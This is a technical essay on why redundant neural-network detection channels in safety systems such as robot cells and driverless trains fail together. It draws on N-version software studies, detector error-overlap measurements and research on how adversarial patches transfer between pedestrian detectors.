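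There is also little reason to expect a factor developed for hardware to suit trained networks. The checklists mostly concern physical causes, but two networks can run on well-protected computers in different rooms and still miss the same kneeling worker. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) similarly noted in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that hardware designers could assume parts mainly wear out independently, whereas separately written conventional programs can contain related design faults. Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe these shared errors, because the chance of a shared error varies with the input.

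### Why independently built channels fail together

Eckhardt and Lee imagined a large population of programmers who all write a program to the same specification. For each input x, some proportion θ(x) of their programs gives a wrong answer, and this proportion measures how difficult the input is. If two programs come from the population at random, the probability that both fail on a random input is

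P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average failure probability and Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty over inputs. A variance cannot be negative, so the programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts. They fail independently only if practically every input is equally difficult.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended this to programs developed by different methods, which may find different inputs difficult. For the robot cell, let a(x) and b(x) be the probabilities that channels A and B miss a person in an approach of kind x. If the channels miss independently once the kind of approach is fixed, then

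P(both miss) = p_A p_B + Cov(a, b)

The covariance is positive if the same approaches tend to be hard for both channels, and negative if approaches that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When both networks are fixed and the exact sequence of images is given, a and b are each either 0 or 1, and the formula measures how often the machine receives inputs in both error sets.

Suppose each channel misses people in 99.9 per cent of approaches with probability 10⁻⁴, and in the remaining 0.1 per cent, perhaps when someone is crouching, with probability 0.9. Each channel then misses about one approach in 1,000 overall:

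0.999 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.001 × 0.9 ≈ 10⁻³

The probability that both miss is

0.999 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.001 × 0.81 ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁴

This is about 800 times the 10⁻⁶ expected if the channels failed independently. At ten approaches an hour, one channel would miss someone every 100 hours on average, and both would miss the same person every 123 hours, so the second camera and network would add little protection. Even with ten such channels, all of them would miss the person in about one approach in 2,900.

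The result is quite different if the two channels have trouble with different approaches. If A has trouble with crouching people and B with people in dark clothes, and each group again makes up 0.1 per cent of approaches, both channels miss the person in only about 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ of approaches. That is a fifth of the rate expected if the channels failed independently, although neither channel has improved individually. Littlewood and Miller showed that doing better than independence is possible in theory, and this is the best argument for making redundant channels as different as possible.

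The example also shows why β is an awkward way to describe two networks. Both networks in the table are the same as in the first example, and only the frequency of crouching differs.

| Share of crouching people | Each channel misses | Both miss | Share of one channel's misses in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 81% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 43% |
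| 1 in 100,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 7% |

The share of failures common to both networks, which corresponds to β, ranges from 7 to 81 per cent for the same pair of networks, so a manufacturer could not safely apply a value measured in one hall to another.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known test of independence used conventional software. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities each to write a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests, and in 1984 Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million more.

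Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in about 1 per cent of tests. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests, when only about 126 such tests would be expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs of programs failed together far more often than this average suggests. Program 8 failed 323 times, and program 20, from the other university, failed in all of those tests. If their failures had been independent, the two would hardly ever have failed together. A system that failed only when both programs failed would have been as unreliable as program 8 alone.

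The shared mistakes had ordinary causes. Several students forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line, and four compared the cosines of angles where limited numerical precision made the comparison unreliable. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the task were hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar.

Redundancy still helped. A later review, *Modelling software design diversity*, reports that groups of three programs that decided by majority were on average ten times as reliable as single programs. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs, so the average is a poor guide to the reliability of a particular group. The review concludes that engineers cannot claim a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ for a pair of versions just because each has a failure probability of 10⁻³, and that they have to measure the reliability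 of the pair.

Knight and Leveson also criticised a shortcut for doing this, which is to run two versions side by side and assume they are right whenever they agree. In the first crouching example, 10,000 approaches would produce about eight misses by both channels and about four by only one of them. Comparing the two channels' records would reveal only the four. Testing the pair therefore still requires an independent record of who entered.

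### How often trained networks share errors

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation ρ between the errors of two small image classifiers. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the networks always fail together. For two networks with the same error probability p,

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

When p is small, ρ therefore plays almost the same role as β. The table compares pairs of networks that had the same training images, design and method of setting the starting weights with pairs that differed in all three. The last two rows follow from the formula.

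| | Letters, same | Letters, different | CIFAR-10, same | CIFAR-10, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each network | 8.8% | 10.4% | 27.7% | 33.7% |
| Correlation of errors | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Both wrong | 6.5% | 6.5% | 22% | 26% |
| Both wrong, if independent | 0.8% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 11% |

Nearly all the reduction in correlation came from using separate training images. But the networks trained on separate images were also less accurate, so the pairs were wrong together just as often on letters and more often on CIFAR-10. Lower correlation does not help if it comes only from extra errors that the other network does not make.

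Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to train networks to make different errors. They could reduce the average correlation to zero, but the individual networks then performed worse. Giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit reduced the correlation more efficiently, but the errors were still not close to independent.

Part of the correlation arises because some images are harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Gottschalk and colleagues checked this by sorting the images by the networks' uncertainty. Even within the most uncertain eighth, the correlation was between 0.23 and 0.45, so this measure of difficulty did not account for all the shared errors.

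These were very simple networks with high error rates, and the only design change was one added layer. Object detectors differ much more from one another. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) compares seven of them on 2,000 images from a driving simulator. For each pair, it reports the share of objects that both detectors got wrong and the share that at least one got wrong. The other columns of the table are calculated from those two figures.

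| Pair of detectors | Average error rate | Both wrong | Both wrong, if independent | Share of errors in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 18.8% | 14.5% | 3.5% | 77% |
| YOLOv8n and SSD | 21.4% | 15.3% | 4.6% | 72% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 18.5% | 9.6% | 3.4% | 52% |
| YOLOv8n and FCOS | 17.4% | 7.8% | 3.0% | 45% |
| FCOS and SSD | 19.6% | 7.1% | 3.9% | 36% |

The two YOLO detectors, which belong to the same design family, shared about three quarters of their errors. Pairs with different designs usually shared fewer, except for YOLOv8n and SSD. The errors include false alarms and errors on vehicles, so the shares are not β factors for missed people. The shares are still several times the 10 per cent that Ding and colleagues considered conservative for hardware.

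A cheaper form of redundancy is to run one network on images from several cameras. In Nagao and Machida's tests, YOLOv8n got 19.4 per cent of objects wrong with one camera. With a second camera 30 centimetres to the side, both views failed on 15.5 per cent of objects, and with five cameras, all five views failed on 9.7 per cent. Running a different detector, RT-DETR, alongside YOLOv8n on the first camera did just as well as adding the four extra cameras. The comparison puts the extra cameras at somewhat of a disadvantage, because Nagao and Machida scored every view against the objects visible from the centre camera.

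A slightly different view probably helps more with some faults than others. *Modelling software design diversity* describes an experiment on Knight and Leveson's programs in which researchers repeated failed calculations with slightly changed input. The repeat failure rate ranged from 0 to 99 per cent, depending on the fault. In the robot cell, a second camera might well avoid a reflection on the first camera's lens, but it may not help if the detector misses kneeling workers, because both cameras would show the same pose.

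The overlap can also change after testing. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, found in simulated driving that further training a neural controller could make its safety monitor less effective, because a growing share of the remaining hazards were ones the monitor could not handle. The manufacturer therefore has to test the pair again if it retrains either of the robot cell's networks.

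### Six channels on a freight train

The obstacle detector for driverless freight trains has three modules of two channels each, and its low calculated rate of dangerous failures depends heavily on the channels failing independently. The two channels in a module have separate cameras, processors and power supplies. One is neural and the other conventional, though Gleirscher and colleagues would also allow two differently trained networks. The train brakes as soon as the three modules disagree, so it hits an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

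With each channel missing 4 per cent of obstacles and two demands a day, the calculation is

2/24 × (0.04²)³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour

This is about 300 times better than the 10⁻⁷ limit that Gleirscher and colleagues take from SIL 3, and they conclude that the design is already certifiable with cameras alone.

The limit permits the system to miss about one obstacle in 830,000. If all six channels missed the same kind of obstacle, such as a pale object against snow, and slightly more than one obstacle in 830,000 were of that kind, the train would exceed the limit even if the channels detected every other obstacle. Nagao and Machida's results suggest that a much larger overlap is plausible. If each additional channel detected only half of the obstacles that all the previous channels had missed, the six channels together would miss one in 800. The rate would then be about 10⁻⁴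 per hour, 1,000 times the limit.

Gleirscher and colleagues propose to test the channels' independence by finding the pixels on which each channel based its decision and checking statistically whether the two sets are related. If they are, developers should retrain the network or change its structure. The paper reports no results from this test, and it is doubtful that the test could establish the independence the calculation needs. Two good channels should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so related pixels need not mean that the channels miss the same obstacles. Two channels could also rely on different parts of a person, one on the head and the other on the legs, and both miss someone crouching behind a box.

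Fog, snow and sandstorms could blind all the cameras at once. Gleirscher and colleagues leave these conditions out of their analysis because they expect at least one channel to detect that its images have become useless and stop the train. This expectation is reasonable for a white-out, but less so for light fog in which the images still look normal.

They also acknowledge that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as a defence against random hardware faults. They therefore propose certifying the detector under ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that allows the analysis to include errors left by imperfect training.

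Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that demonstrating a correlation low enough for two channels to reach the target takes about as much data as testing the whole system, which for the robot cell is again roughly 30 million approaches. The seven-week test is enough only if the manufacturer has some other convincing reason to believe that the channels are independent.

### Attacks that transfer between networks

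If either of two networks can stop a robot arm, a printed pattern that hides a worker from only one of them does little harm. But a pattern designed to fool one network often fools others too, a property called transferability. According to Gao's *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, Szegedy and colleagues first described this in 2013 for networks with different training data and settings, and others later found it between quite different kinds of model. One likely reason is that networks trained on similar pictures learn some of the same faint cues, which Ilyas and colleagues studied as non-robust features.

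Huang and colleagues tested adversarial patterns made for one pedestrian detector on others. The detectors included several versions of YOLO; Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions of the image and then classifies them; and D-DETR, which uses a transformer.

| Pattern made for | Tested on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO-v5 | YOLO-v2 | 87% |
| D-DETR | YOLO versions | 74 to 75% |
| YOLO versions | D-DETR | 16 to 62% |
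| YOLO versions | Faster R-CNN | 4 to 30% |

Suppose a pattern hides its wearer from a YOLO network in half of all approaches, and that these rates apply to whole approaches. With a single channel, PL d then allows one approach by a wearer every 57 years. Adding another YOLO network would raise this only to about one every 50 years, but adding Faster R-CNN would raise it to one every 2 to 17 years. A second network with a different architecture would therefore make a shirt designed for one network much less dangerous, but it would not reduce the uncertainty about how often anyone wears such a shirt.

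Yan and colleagues, however, report that their patches transferred well in both directions between YOLO detectors and Faster R-CNN. The low rates that Huang and colleagues found may therefore be specific to their pattern, and a manufacturer should not treat them as an upper limit. In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), camouflage patterns reduced the average precision of YOLO detectors by a mean of about 37 per cent.

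Patches not optimised for object detection had much less effect. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), such patches lowered the scores of four detectors by only 3 to 4 points out of 100. Adding natural noise to the same images increased the drop to between 16 and 21 points, but noise alone would also have lowered the scores, so the increase may not be due to the patches.

Some of these losses would still stop the robot arm, as would the badly placed boxes in other tests. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* describes cases where a detector split a person into several boxes, one around the head and another around the patch and legs.

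All these rates are for an attacker who designs a pattern for one network and hopes it works on another. An attacker with copies of both networks can search for a pattern that fools both, and low transfer protects much less against that.

### Whether transfer predicts ordinary shared misses

Tests of whether adversarial examples transfer between two channels need only a few hundred images, whereas cases where both channels miss the same person in normal operation may be too rare to count. Transferability would therefore be a useful measure if it also indicated how often these joint misses occur.

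The half-space model partly supports this idea. Suppose one camera feeds both networks, each network's nearest error is at distance d, and camera noise makes each network miss one image in 1,000. The angle between the directions to the two boundaries then determines how well attacks transfer and how often noise makes both networks miss.

| Angle between directions | Attack on A also fools B at length | Shortest change that fools both | Both miss in noise |
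|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | d | d | 10⁻³ |
| 30° | 1.15d | 1.04d | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 60° | 2d | 1.15d | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 90° | never | 1.41d | 10⁻⁶ |

In this model, networks between which attacks transfer easily are also more likely to miss a person at the same time in random noise. At 90 degrees, an attack designed for one network never fools the other, and the networks fail independently in noise. Adding the second network then reduces the miss rate a thousandfold, but an attacker who knows both networks needs a change only 41 per cent longer than the one that fools a single network. Redundancy can therefore protect well against random noise but poorly against a well-informed attacker, just as a single network can be reliable in noise and still easy to attack.

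But camera noise causes few of the misses that matter in the robot cell. If a crate hides most of a worker, two networks may both miss the worker because the images contain too little information. This could happen even if the networks had learned completely different features and attacks hardly transferred between them. Transfer also depends on which network the attack was made for. Patterns made for D-DETR fooled YOLO detectors about 74 per cent of the time, while those made for YOLO fooled D-DETR in as few as 16 per cent of cases. The probability that both networks miss the same person has no such direction, so neither figure alone can be used to estimate it.

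No published study appears to have measured attack transfer and shared ordinary misses on the same detectors. The closest evidence comes from comparing two studies. Huang and colleagues found that attacks transferred best within the YOLO family, and Nagao and Machida found that YOLO detectors shared many of their ordinary errors. This fits the idea that similar designs lead to similar weaknesses, but SSD shared nearly as many errors with YOLOv8n despite its different design. SSD was also the least accurate of the five detectors whose individual scores Nagao and Machida report. A weak detector may miss most of the objects that a better one finds difficult, and that kind of overlap has no obvious connection with adversarial patterns.

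A direct test would not be difficult, because Nagao and Machida have published their images and detection results, which cover all 21 pairs of their seven detectors. Someone could make a patch for each detector, try it on the other six and check whether the pairs between which patches transfer most also miss the most people in common. Those detectors get roughly a fifth of objects wrong, so even a close match would not show whether the relation holds for channels that each miss one person in several thousand.
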